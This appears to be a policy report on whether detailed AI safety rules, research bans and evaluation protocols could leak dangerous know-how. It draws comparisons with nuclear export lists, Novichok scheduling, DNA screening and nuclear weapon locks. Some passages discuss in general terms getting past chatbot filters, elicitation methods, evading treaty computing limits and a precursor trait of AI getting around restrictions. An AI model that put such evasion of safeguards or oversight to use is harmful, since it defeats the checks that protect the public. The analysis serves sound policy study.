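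They consider shared infrastructure a harder case because computers and software that help people study safety can also help them build more capable models, or harmful ones. The added risk may be small, since much infrastructure already exists. They also think that high-level testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, probably exposes no sensitive information. The sensitive part would be the tests, so a regulation that required developers to run their tests in Inspect would disclose very little.

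How much an evaluation reveals depends largely on what it tests. Governments could share a test for biased or false answers without revealing secrets, but a test of hacking ability might draw on knowledge of real weaknesses in national infrastructure. A hard test can also become a target that developers compete to beat, which speeds up progress on whatever it measures. Bucknall and colleagues note that this could be useful if the test measures safety.

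These ratings come from reasoning about each area, not from tracking what happened after governments shared something. The paper also doesn't say that rivals should avoid the two harder areas. Partners in a joint project learn more than readers of a published rule, because they talk to each other and see each other's equipment, but there are far fewer of them. Even so, the comparison suggests that a regulator deciding what to publish should consider the subject before the level of detail. Ten detailed pages on measuring computing power are probably safer to publish than one page on how to get a model to attack a power grid.

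### Rules that must name forbidden research

A ban on research has to describe what scientists may not study, whereas a rule about models doesn't have to describe the research behind them. Research bans are therefore the most likely kind of rule to spread dangerous ideas through their text, if any kind does.

The most developed example is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. They argue that limits on computing would fail if algorithms kept improving. Algorithms improve steadily each year, and a single invention can also bring a sudden gain. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

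Their draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the computing it needs;
- methods for training a model across scattered sites, or for evading the treaty's computing limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Their commentary adds that the treaty might later have to cover other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired systems and genetic algorithms.

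A rival laboratory would learn nothing from most of the treaty's list. Every developer knows that better algorithms and chips lead to better AI, and the list covers all of them, so it doesn't show which are promising. The item on distributed training is more useful to someone trying to violate the treaty, because it points to a way around inspections. But companies such as Prime Intellect already work openly on this kind of training.

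The danger would come later, when officials apply these categories to particular ideas. The draft creates a Research Controls division that would sort restricted research into work it monitors and work it prohibits. Scientists could ask the division which category a project falls into, and the division could revise the categories as conditions change. National agencies would explain the categories to researchers in neighbouring fields. Many of these researchers would be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

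Readers would learn from a ban on a specific technique that experts expect it to work, and they might need little computing power to act on this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up paper, cites an analysis of the new algorithms in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these algorithms with computing power equal to fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations in total.

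Suppose the division publishes its rulings on forty proposed techniques and prohibits three. Eight H100s running at about 40% of their top speed can perform 10^21 operations in under four days. If a secret team used that many operations to test each technique, it would need almost five months to try all forty, but only eleven days to try the three prohibited ones. The treaty's limits on computing wouldn't expose the team in either case, because its chip cluster and its training runs would both be too small to require monitoring.

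The real benefit would probably be smaller. Scher reports that many ideas that succeed in small experiments disappoint at larger scale, and that several of the most important innovations only show their full value in large training runs, which are easier to detect. A ban would also discourage people from using what they learned. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

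The division could avoid much of the problem by publishing a list of allowed methods. In the draft treaty, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. Such a list names techniques that everyone is already allowed to use, so it doesn't reveal which others are promising. However, harmless new methods would also need approval.

Scher and colleagues worry mainly about leaks from parts of the system other than its research categories. They list the exposure of sensitive information through verification among the treaty's downsides, but not the possibility that the categories might inform someone. They would also have each country set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. But if the division amended its public categories after receiving such a report, the amendment could reveal that someone had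 made a discovery.

The follow-up paper does not specify which research to prohibit. One of the 28 verification methods it describes is to have an AI system review developers' code and report only what is relevant to compliance, without exposing trade secrets to human inspectors. The paper's example of a finding is "this code implements a novel training algorithm". Inspectors from a rival country would learn from this finding that the algorithm exists and who has it, though they would not see the algorithm itself.

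### Bans on what a system can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would prohibit capabilities rather than research topics. Sanders and Casar's official summary of the bill defines a superintelligent system as one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had established clear rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

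The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

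The article's main complaint is that these traits describe products already in use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. That may be a serious objection to the ban, but it makes disclosure less worrying. If the sponsors are right, a rival laboratory can see from existing models that both traits are possible, without reading the bill. The quoted wording also describes only what a system can do, not how to build one.

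Prosecutors would need a more exact standard than the bill's wording, which doesn't settle whether a model that doubles the pace of research "greatly" accelerates it. A court or the new agency would eventually have to decide how to measure the acceleration and how much is too much, and those decisions could contain the test methods that the bill leaves out. Sanders and Casar do not discuss this possibility in their summary.

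### Could governments classify the research?

Another approach is to keep the dangerous research itself secret. Mark and Scher examine how a classification scheme for AI research would fare in American courts, using nuclear secrecy as their model. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons and producing the nuclear material for them, unless officials decided that publishing it would do no harm. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment anyone produces it, even an academic who has never worked for the government.

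This kind of definition discloses almost nothing. It names a subject, but a physicist who reads it can't tell which calculations matter. Congress could presumably write an equally short definition for AI, such as "all information about training general-purpose models above a certain level of capability."

American constitutional law makes such a broad rule hard to enforce. An order that stops someone from publishing is a "prior restraint", and courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing a classification scheme against AI researchers would probably lead to prior restraints. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. They also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms people write to train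 models, though not the weights. Classification would therefore restrict the part of AI development with the strongest legal protection.

The closest precedent dates from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article that supposedly explained how to make a hydrogen bomb. A district court blocked it at the government's request. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, so no higher court ruled on the "born secret" doctrine, under which nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment it is created. By suing, officials had also confirmed that they took the article seriously.

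The government would find an AI case harder to win. It had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons can do, but the risk from AI research is more speculative. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. They expect courts to uphold a restraint on AI research only if hard evidence supports it. The government would then have to persuade a judge that a particular finding was dangerous, and the proof might reveal more than the finding. Mark and Scher describe a similar problem in prosecutions for leaking secrets. A trial can force officials to declassify more material or confirm that a leak was genuine, so agencies often discipline the leaker privately instead.

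Mark and Scher recognise that enforcement can disclose secrets. They pay less attention to what the definitions might disclose, and their legal advice would tend to make definitions more informative. They argue that courts will consider how specific AI rules are when deciding whether to strike them down. A narrow category has a better chance in court than a vague one, but it also tells readers more about what the government is hiding.

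This trade-off may be worse for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Someone who learned a nuclear secret still needed material that was almost impossible to get. Mark and Scher point out that the barriers to AI development are much lower, and people can share research and even begin developing AI on personal computers.

### Evidence given to overseers

The clearest recent claim that safety information could help other developers was about the evidence in an assessment, not the wording of a rule. "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (METR, November 2026) examined, with access to internal data, how far AI was speeding up the company's research. As Reason reported, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to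 the use of AI in research and development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers.

If Anthropic was right, the evidence met the first three conditions for a harmful disclosure: it was new, rival laboratories lacked it, and they had the staff and chips to use it. It is harder to say whether the harm would have outweighed the benefit of letting outsiders check METR's conclusion. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the evidence from competitors, and readers who can't see the redacted material can't tell how much of it was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable.

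Rivals also learn from the published conclusion. A laboratory that doubted AI could speed up its research now has an outside estimate that it did so for Anthropic. This is the same sort of idea hazard as OpenAI's announcement of o1, but every large developer was already trying to automate its research, so few of them probably needed encouragement.

To enforce the ban on the first precursor trait in the Sanders and Casar bill, an agency would need the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Kodama and Chen quote the whole requirement in one sentence. Nothing in it would help a rival, but a developer's full answer might.

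In the table below, the last column gives the confidence in each judgement. It is lower for rules that don't exist yet.

| Content | What it reveals | Who could use it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General computing thresholds in SB 53 and the EU AI Act | Where legal duties begin, not where danger does | Developers that want to stay below the line | High |
| A lower threshold for one type of model | That officials worry about small models in that field | States and small laboratories choosing what to build | Moderate; the hint is real but weak |
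| General duties in SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code | Which harms officials fear | Almost nobody | High |
| The EU Code's provisions on security and testers' access | Which attackers a developer must at least plan for, and what testers need to see | Possibly foreign intelligence services | Fairly high that the gain is small |
| A detailed test protocol with elicitation methods | How to get more out of a model | Rival laboratories and people misusing open-weight models | Moderate; none of these laws contains one |
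| Broad categories of restricted research | That better algorithms and chips produce better AI | Almost nobody | Fairly high |
| Published rulings on particular techniques | Which ideas experts expect to work | Small skilled teams and secret state programmes | Low; no such body exists |
| The two precursor traits quoted by Reason | Abilities that the sponsors say current models have | Almost nobody | High, unless officials add traits that nobody has yet observed |
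| Evidence and incident reports | How a developer got its results, or how thieves got in | Rival laboratories and other thieves | Moderate; the main example rests on Anthropic's own account |

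## What happened when other fields published lists of dangerous items or shared safety technology?

Other fields have been deciding what to publish about dangerous technology for much longer than AI regulators have. Governments have published lists of sensitive nuclear equipment since 1974. They left a group of nerve agents off a public list for about 25 years before adding it. DNA manufacturers check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In the 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about a lock it had invented for nuclear weapons. None of these cases clearly shows whether sharing information helped people build weapons, because weapon builders rarely say where they learned to do it.

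### Nuclear export lists

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may sell certain equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if international inspectors can check how the buyer uses it. The treaty covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling nuclear material, but doesn't list specific machines. According to NTI's *Zangger Committee (ZAC)*, a group of supplier countries began drafting a list in 1971 under the Swiss official Claude Zangger. They published it in 1974, according to the Turkish think tank EDAM. It is called the "trigger list" because exporting a listed item to a country outside the treaty triggers a requirement for inspections and for a promise not to use the item in explosives.

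There is no well-documented case of a nuclear weapons programme learning what it needed from the trigger list. A government that wanted a bomb could still use the list that way, because it names the equipment a programme needs and has the authority of countries that have built plants with that equipment.

Pakistan's nuclear programme had more useful information than a published list. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor in the European uranium enrichment industry, went home in 1975 with stolen designs that showed how the parts fitted together and the names of suppliers that Pakistan's buyers could contact.

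The buyers then benefited from gaps in the control lists. In the late 1970s a British company legally sold Pakistan electrical equipment for its enrichment plant, because Britain's export controls didn't cover it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought a lot of ordinary industrial equipment for a secret weapons programme. The suppliers responded by making their lists more detailed. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* describes a revision in 1992 and 1993 that added about 65 "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. The revision also updated the guidelines of a second group of exporters, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to match the Zangger Committee's more detailed list.

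A published list helps a proliferator see which purchases will attract attention, though this doesn't teach them how to build a weapon. Adding missing items to the list reduces this advantage.

The lists probably couldn't have worked in secret. A machine-tool company can't apply for a licence unless it knows that its product needs one. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the Zangger Committee's explanation that countries receiving listed items should use the same list when they decide whether to re-export them. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) points out that companies, regulators and foreign governments always interpret control lists differently, even when they share the same text. Vaguer entries would presumably have made this worse.

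The number of weapons programmes the lists slowed or prevented is harder to estimate. The committee says its work helps to prevent diversion to weapons, but it is judging its own work. Few countries have built nuclear weapons since 1974, but alliances, inspections and the treaty itself could also explain that. The best evidence that detailed lists helped is that buyers repeatedly exploited gaps in them, which would have been pointless if the listed items had been just as easy to buy.

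Unlike these lists, which name machines, AI rules would name techniques that a reader may be able to use right away, such as a new elicitation technique. A country that reads about a listed machine still has to get one, and a customs officer can seize it. Export lists also have to reach thousands of companies and officials around the world, far more readers than an AI testing protocol needs. The closest AI equivalent is a list of controlled chips, which sellers need to read and from which a would-be buyer learns very little.

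### What weapons designers couldn't write down

People who own the right equipment may still not know how to make it work. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building a bomb. They defined it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). People generally have to work together to pass on tacit knowledge, whereas explicit knowledge can be shared in a document or computer file.

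MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, thought the difficulty would be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

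MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons, and the last designers trained no successors, the world would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have uninvented them. The textbooks would survive, but a country that wanted the weapons back would have to work out much of the craft again. Nick Ritchie has since built this idea into a theory of disarmament in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), which includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

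This would help explain why published lists did so little visible damage. Readers can learn almost none of the necessary skill from a list of equipment, and those who already have the skill hardly need the list.

It is hard to measure how much protection the missing skill gave. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949, four years after the original. Those four years included the time needed to produce plutonium, so they don't show how long Soviet engineers spent relearning what the documents left out. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins with a long list of what else a country needs, including nuclear material, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. The lack of any one of these might have stopped a reader of the trigger list before the lack of skill did.

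### The nerve agents that governments wouldn't discuss

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any chemical, listed or not, to kill or injure people through its toxicity. Its three public lists, called schedules, determine what countries must declare and let inspectors see. Schedule 1, the strictest, contains chemicals with few or no known uses except as weapons or ingredients for them.

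When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, its Schedule 1 omitted the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Western governments already knew about them. According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) in *Updating the CWC*, these governments kept quiet because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and thought that publicising a new class of nerve agent could lead others to make it. The second reason is also the argument against publishing detailed AI safety requirements.

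Russia, which denies having made the agents, gave a different explanation in a paper circulated by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty. Russia said that countries kept quiet because changing the text could have delayed the treaty's start. Both explanations could be true, though each government has an interest in the account it gives.

The silence continued after the information was published. About a decade before the treaty's lists changed, Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, published a memoir containing what he said were the agents' structures. In a leaked cable, the U.S. State Department (2009) told its diplomats to "avoid any substantive discussion" of the book at a meeting of countries that coordinate chemical and biological export controls. Refusing to comment can still be useful after a leak, because if a government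 confirmed the information, readers would know the author was right.

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby and had no connection with them, died that summer after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain accused Russia of the attack, and Russia denied it.

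The attack exposed a drawback of keeping quiet. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reviews what the OPCW's scientific advisers could find when its director-general asked them about new nerve agents. Publicly available sources gave conflicting accounts of what the chemicals were. The advisers found no verifiable documents on how toxic they were, how to treat victims, what protective equipment to wear or how to detect them. Some military laboratories presumably knew more, but the international body responsible for the ban had little information.

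The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 in October 2018. Russia responded with its own list, which included a different group of chemicals that the United States had studied during the Cold War. The OPCW's executive council accepted the first proposal and rejected the second, but both went to the full membership after formal objections. In November 2019, after Russia had dropped its most disputed item, the members adopted both lists by consensus. These were the first changes to the schedules, and they took effect in June 2020.

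By then, keeping the details among diplomats had become impractical. The OPCW didn't publish the contents of the Russian proposal, but the US Department of Commerce did, because it wanted companies to say how the new entries would affect legitimate business. Regulators usually have to show a rule to the people who will follow it to find out whether it is workable.

Under the new entries, countries must declare facilities that work with the listed chemicals and allow inspections. In response to the entries, the OPCW also added some of the chemicals to the reference database its laboratories use to identify samples, as its scientific advisers had recommended. The delay may have let one important site escape these requirements. Costanzi and Koblentz note that countries don't have to declare facilities they have already dismantled, and that a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced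 the demolition of the institute where the agents reportedly originated.

Publication also had a drawback, because it removed some of the uncertainty that had protected the information. Kelle describes the scientific discussion as moving "from speculation to scientific fact". Before 2019, readers had several inconsistent accounts of what a Novichok was, some of them probably wrong. The amendment showed them which chemicals the world's governments took seriously. In Bostrom's terms this is closer to an attention hazard than a data hazard, since the names had appeared elsewhere.

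There is no public evidence that anyone made a nerve agent because of the amendment. But only six years have passed, and a failed or undiscovered attempt would leave no public trace.

The next known poisoning is ambiguous evidence. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW (2020) found that the chemical resembled two of the new entries but was not itself on the schedules, and kept the identifying details in a classified report. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) contrasts it with the compound used on Skripal, which countries must now declare.

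The poisoning suggests more clearly that the lists were incomplete than that the poisoners had read the amendment and picked something just outside it. An unlisted chemical gave them no legal protection, because the treaty banned the poisoning either way, and they may have used something made years earlier. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of the gaps in the lists in April, when they urged members to replace an entry that named a single chemical with one that covered its whole family. In an article on their later work, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022) said that the international controls were struggling to keep up.

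Kelle proposes relying more on the general ban, which also covers unlisted chemicals. AI regulators could copy that structure by combining a broad duty to prevent mass harm with a short list of specific tests. But the broad duty would be much harder to apply than the chemical ban. Investigators can usually tell whether a chemical has poisoned someone, but a developer, a regulator and a court may disagree about whether an AI model that has not yet harmed anyone is dangerous.

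The analogy also fails because the schedules name chemicals without explaining how to make them, whereas in an AI testing protocol the procedure may be the sensitive part. A person who has only a chemical's name still needs a laboratory, ingredients and the skill to work safely. Chemical secrets also last longer than elicitation techniques, since the agents the governments kept quiet about were still lethal decades later.

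### Lists of dangerous DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies that make it. Many of these companies screen orders for "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code that could help make a disease or toxin more dangerous. If an order matches, staff check who the customer is and why they want it. Screening requires some kind of list, and the objection is that someone could use a good list to decide which dangerous sequences to make.

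How serious this is depends on what is on the list. The traditional approach compares an order with a list of regulated organisms and toxins. Governments have published those names for years, and the names are of little use to a biologist, who would already know most of them.

A list of dangerous gene functions reveals more than a list of organisms. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, a 2019 article, argued that regulated organisms are only a proxy for what matters, which is whether an ordered sequence could cause significant harm. It called for a detailed catalogue of how genes and proteins can cause such harm. Most genes in even a highly dangerous bacterium have little to do with the danger, so a catalogue that identified the harmful ones would save a reader a great deal of work. It would also contain more expert judgement than a list of names. *Beyond Biosecurity by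 Taxonomic Lists* adds that these databases are costly to maintain, that curators have to make subjective decisions, and that access to the databases is itself a problem.

The people who build screening tools take the objection seriously. *Testing Sequence Screening*, a report on a workshop for practitioners, treats information hazards as a key issue to balance against openness. In *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that malicious actors could learn from a widely shared, curated list. They still chose to make their own screening software, the Common Mechanism, free and open source, and to release the first versions of its databases.

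To limit the risk, the first database of dangerous sequences includes only sequences that were already in public databases and that come from organisms and toxins governments already regulate. The public version therefore reveals little that is new. It also catches less, because it leaves out many sequences that someone could misuse, as Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge. Companies can add their own private lists.

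Secrecy had already caused problems in this field. The US government funded databases and screening tools through programmes with close ties to its defence and intelligence agencies. Wheeler and colleagues report that these were not widely available, that export controls restricted sharing them abroad, and that people in other countries found it hard to trust tools developed in secret. Without inspecting a screening program, a foreign company can't tell whether it blocks harmless orders or sends customers' designs to someone else.

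Open-source screening code lets an attacker study how to evade it. Wheeler and colleagues argue that the software recognises many variants of each listed sequence, that outside reviewers can find and report mistakes, and that wider use makes up for the added risk. They offer this as a judgement and don't report how often people try to evade screening or how often they succeed.

A more recent project shows why companies need an exact common definition. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) ran about 1.1 million sequences through four screening systems that different organisations had built independently. They counted the systems as agreeing when at least one flagged a sequence and none cleared it, or when at least two cleared it and none flagged it. On this measure, the systems agreed on 80.5% of the sequences.

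Agreement was much lower, at 52.8%, for sequences from regulated organisms and toxins, where it mattered most. In most of the remaining cases, there was too little evidence to classify the sequence, often because nobody knows what the gene does. The tools gave conflicting results for 8.5% of these sequences from regulated organisms and toxins.

The team then wrote shared criteria through a public-comment process like those internet engineers use, and applied them to the disputed cases. This cut disputes by 44.3% for regulated viruses and by 10.7% overall. Alexanian and colleagues argue that a phrase such as "capable of endowing or enhancing pathogenicity" is not enough for a rule. An inspector can't tell whether any company is screening properly unless different companies reach the same decision about the same gene.

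That is some of the clearest evidence for specific requirements in any of these fields, because it shows how far competent organisations differ when nobody has settled the details. It doesn't show whether screening prevents attacks. The legal paper *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that AI can now help design dangerous sequences that aren't on any list, so agreement about listed organisms may become less useful.

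The most sensitive information may be which companies screen poorly, rather than the list of dangerous items. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers. It also wants public disclosures to preserve "strategic ambiguity", so that a criminal can't easily work out which companies might let a dangerous order through. Companies' failures can stay secret even if the definition they must meet is published. Other proposals would keep the definitions partly hidden too, by screening orders cryptographically or giving only vetted researchers access to the most sensitive data.

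DNA screening is more like the filters that AI developers put on chatbots than like a test of a model's abilities, because the company checks requests against descriptions of what it shouldn't supply. However, a person who slips an order past a DNA company receives only a small physical sample and still has to do difficult laboratory work. Someone who gets past a chatbot's filter may receive the finished answer, can try again within seconds, and can share the trick with others. Biologists can also build a useful public list from material that was already public and regulated, but AI regulators have no comparable stock of official, long-published elicitation methods.

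### Telling a rival about a lock

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. They are a safety technology, whereas the other three cases involve lists of dangerous things. American engineers developed them around 1960, when the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe and officials worried that a rogue officer, a thief or an ally might set one off.

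The United States had a reason to want the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a nuclear war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. He explained what the locks were for and why they were worth having, but not how to build one. The Soviet Union later put locks on its own weapons, though the public record doesn't establish how much the American disclosure influenced that decision.

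The United States decided against sharing the locks with some other countries. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that after the attacks of September 2001, Bush administration officials debated whether to give them to Pakistan. Many government experts were in favour because they considered Pakistan's weapons among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Others feared that sharing the technology would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, and the administration decided against it. The Clinton administration had declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s for the same reason.

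The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain these different decisions in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A competent engineer who hears about a simple safety device can design a version without help. Complex devices require tacit knowledge, and experts from both countries have to work together at length to transfer it, which may reveal things about the weapons themselves. Governments are more likely to accept that risk if their scientists already know and trust one another.

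His account fits the locks well. The early ones were fairly separate from the bomb, so describing them revealed little about how to build one. Later designs were part of the weapon's inner workings, and fully explaining the lock would have meant explaining part of the bomb. American and Russian weapons scientists did build working relationships after the Cold War and cooperated on nuclear security. But there are only a few cases to compare, and they differ in much besides the technology. For example, the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal in 1962, so it had less to learn from a lock than Pakistan did forty years later.

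RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history to AI. It suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. It also warns against helping China improve its AI capabilities in the process, and says it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and cooperate on risk management protocols or incident reporting.

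McNaughton's choice of what to describe is the useful precedent for someone writing an AI rule. A rule could require developers to make a model's weights unusable without authorisation from several people, and explain why, without describing how any company does it. Such a requirement would help a careful rival while giving a thief almost no useful information.

Many AI safety techniques are harder to separate from the systems they protect. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a better way to detect a model's hidden abilities may also be a better way to bring them out. The American decision also rested on the assumption that the Soviet Union wanted to control its own weapons. A rival AI laboratory probably wants to control its models too, but a criminal group with a downloaded model has no use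 for the safety technique and would look only for ways around it.

### Does tacit knowledge protect AI?

If the need for practical skill kept nuclear weapons hard to build after their general principles became public, it might also keep dangerous AI hard to build. A frontier developer's staff know a great deal that they have never written down, such as which small experiments predict the results of large ones, or what to do when a training run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong. Someone who has only read a regulation lacks this knowledge. The barrier that MacKenzie and Spinardi described therefore probably still exists for training new frontier models, and the cost of chips adds to it.

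The need for practical skill is a weaker barrier against readers who already have most of that skill, as other laboratories' attempts to replicate DeepSeek's R1 suggest. An AI research team can download code, run it the same day and see at once whether it works, while a weapons laboratory that received a drawing still had to make the part and find a way to test it.

Tacit knowledge offers almost no protection once other people have a model's weights, because they can run the model without the skill needed to train it. Unlike someone who steals a warhead, someone who steals weights can also make as many copies as storage allows. Uninvention fails for the same reason. If every AI laboratory closed and its staff forgot how to train models, nobody could easily train a better one, but the existing models would still run.

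Someone using a model to help make a biological weapon still needs the skill to work in a laboratory, even if the model can help with troubleshooting. Cyberattacks don't require this physical work, so the knowledge that matters for them is closer to code.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI may also be taking over some of the skill of building AI. If a model can do work that once required an experienced engineer, someone who copies the model's file also copies part of what that engineer knew. How much is unknown, and METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where judgement learned through long practice probably matters least.

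The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to the parts of an AI rule that name a difficult training method than to protocols that include the exact instructions or code for eliciting a dangerous ability. A reader who learns only the name of a method must still do most of the work, as readers of the trigger list had to, while a reader who has the protocol and a model to run it on has very little left to do.

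## Why do safety rules need to be specific?

If detailed protocols are the part of a rule most likely to help an attacker, a cautious regulator could leave them out and only order developers to make their models safe. But then the developer would usually decide what "safe" means, and perhaps a court would years later.

### Who works out what the law means, and when?

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which lawmakers spell out before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court or regulator decides afterwards. (Standards here are not the technical documents that industry bodies publish.) A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice mainly as a question of cost. A rule costs more to write because officials must find out in advance how people ought to behave. A standard costs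 less to write but more to use, because everyone it covers has to work out what it requires, and a court has to do so again in each dispute.

The government pays to develop a rule once, so rules make most sense when many people do the same thing often. Suppose a regulator would spend $30 million to develop a test for biological risk. Without the test, developers would spend $2 million per new model working out what testing is adequate, and the regulator would spend $1 million judging each answer. The two approaches cost the same at ten models, and the rule is cheaper after that. But if the test goes out of date every year, the rule is cheaper only when developers release more than ten models a year.

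This calculation leaves out Kaplow's other main point, that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A developer that misjudges a standard may release a dangerous model before anyone corrects the mistake, and fining the developer afterwards won't undo a catastrophe.

Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, and later covered the two subjects separately in an encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997). A court that applies a vague standard may have to weigh dozens of facts, while a rule fixed in advance can be very short. The computing limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues take up only a line or two. Where a short definition is enough, developers can therefore have certainty without a long protocol.

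### Starting with principles

By Kaplow's reasoning, standards suit frontier AI because the industry is small and its technology changes quickly. *From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, similarly recommends that policymakers start with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and move towards specific rules as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise.

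The principles would come with close supervision. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Outside evaluators would test models and check developers' claims, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Schuett and colleagues also want governments to build up expertise urgently, because regulators need it to judge safety cases and supervise developers.

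Their advice rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

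Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if some of these points are wrong. It would suit a world where adequate safety measures already existed, outsiders could improve them about as well as developers can, and legal certainty was a major aim.

The assumption about incentives doesn't clearly favour either approach, as they point out. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule. More depends on the claim that judging a company's practices is easier than prescribing them. That claim is plausible for a single safety case. But a company whose safety case fails will ask what would have been enough, and the regulator's answer will be the start of a rule.

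Schuett and colleagues applied their approach to nine practices on a British government list and found that the right level of detail varies by practice. The table covers six of the nine. The last column, which is not from their paper, is a rough judgement of what publishing an exact rule for each practice would reveal.

| Practice | How specific the requirement should be for now | What an exact public text might reveal |
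|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Very little |
| Channels for reporting ordinary software flaws | Relatively specific | Very little |
| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific | Perhaps how to remove a mark |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In the middle | How defences work, if it describes them |
| Capability evaluations and attacks by testers | Rather abstract | Dangerous tasks and elicitation methods |
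| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | What filters look for |

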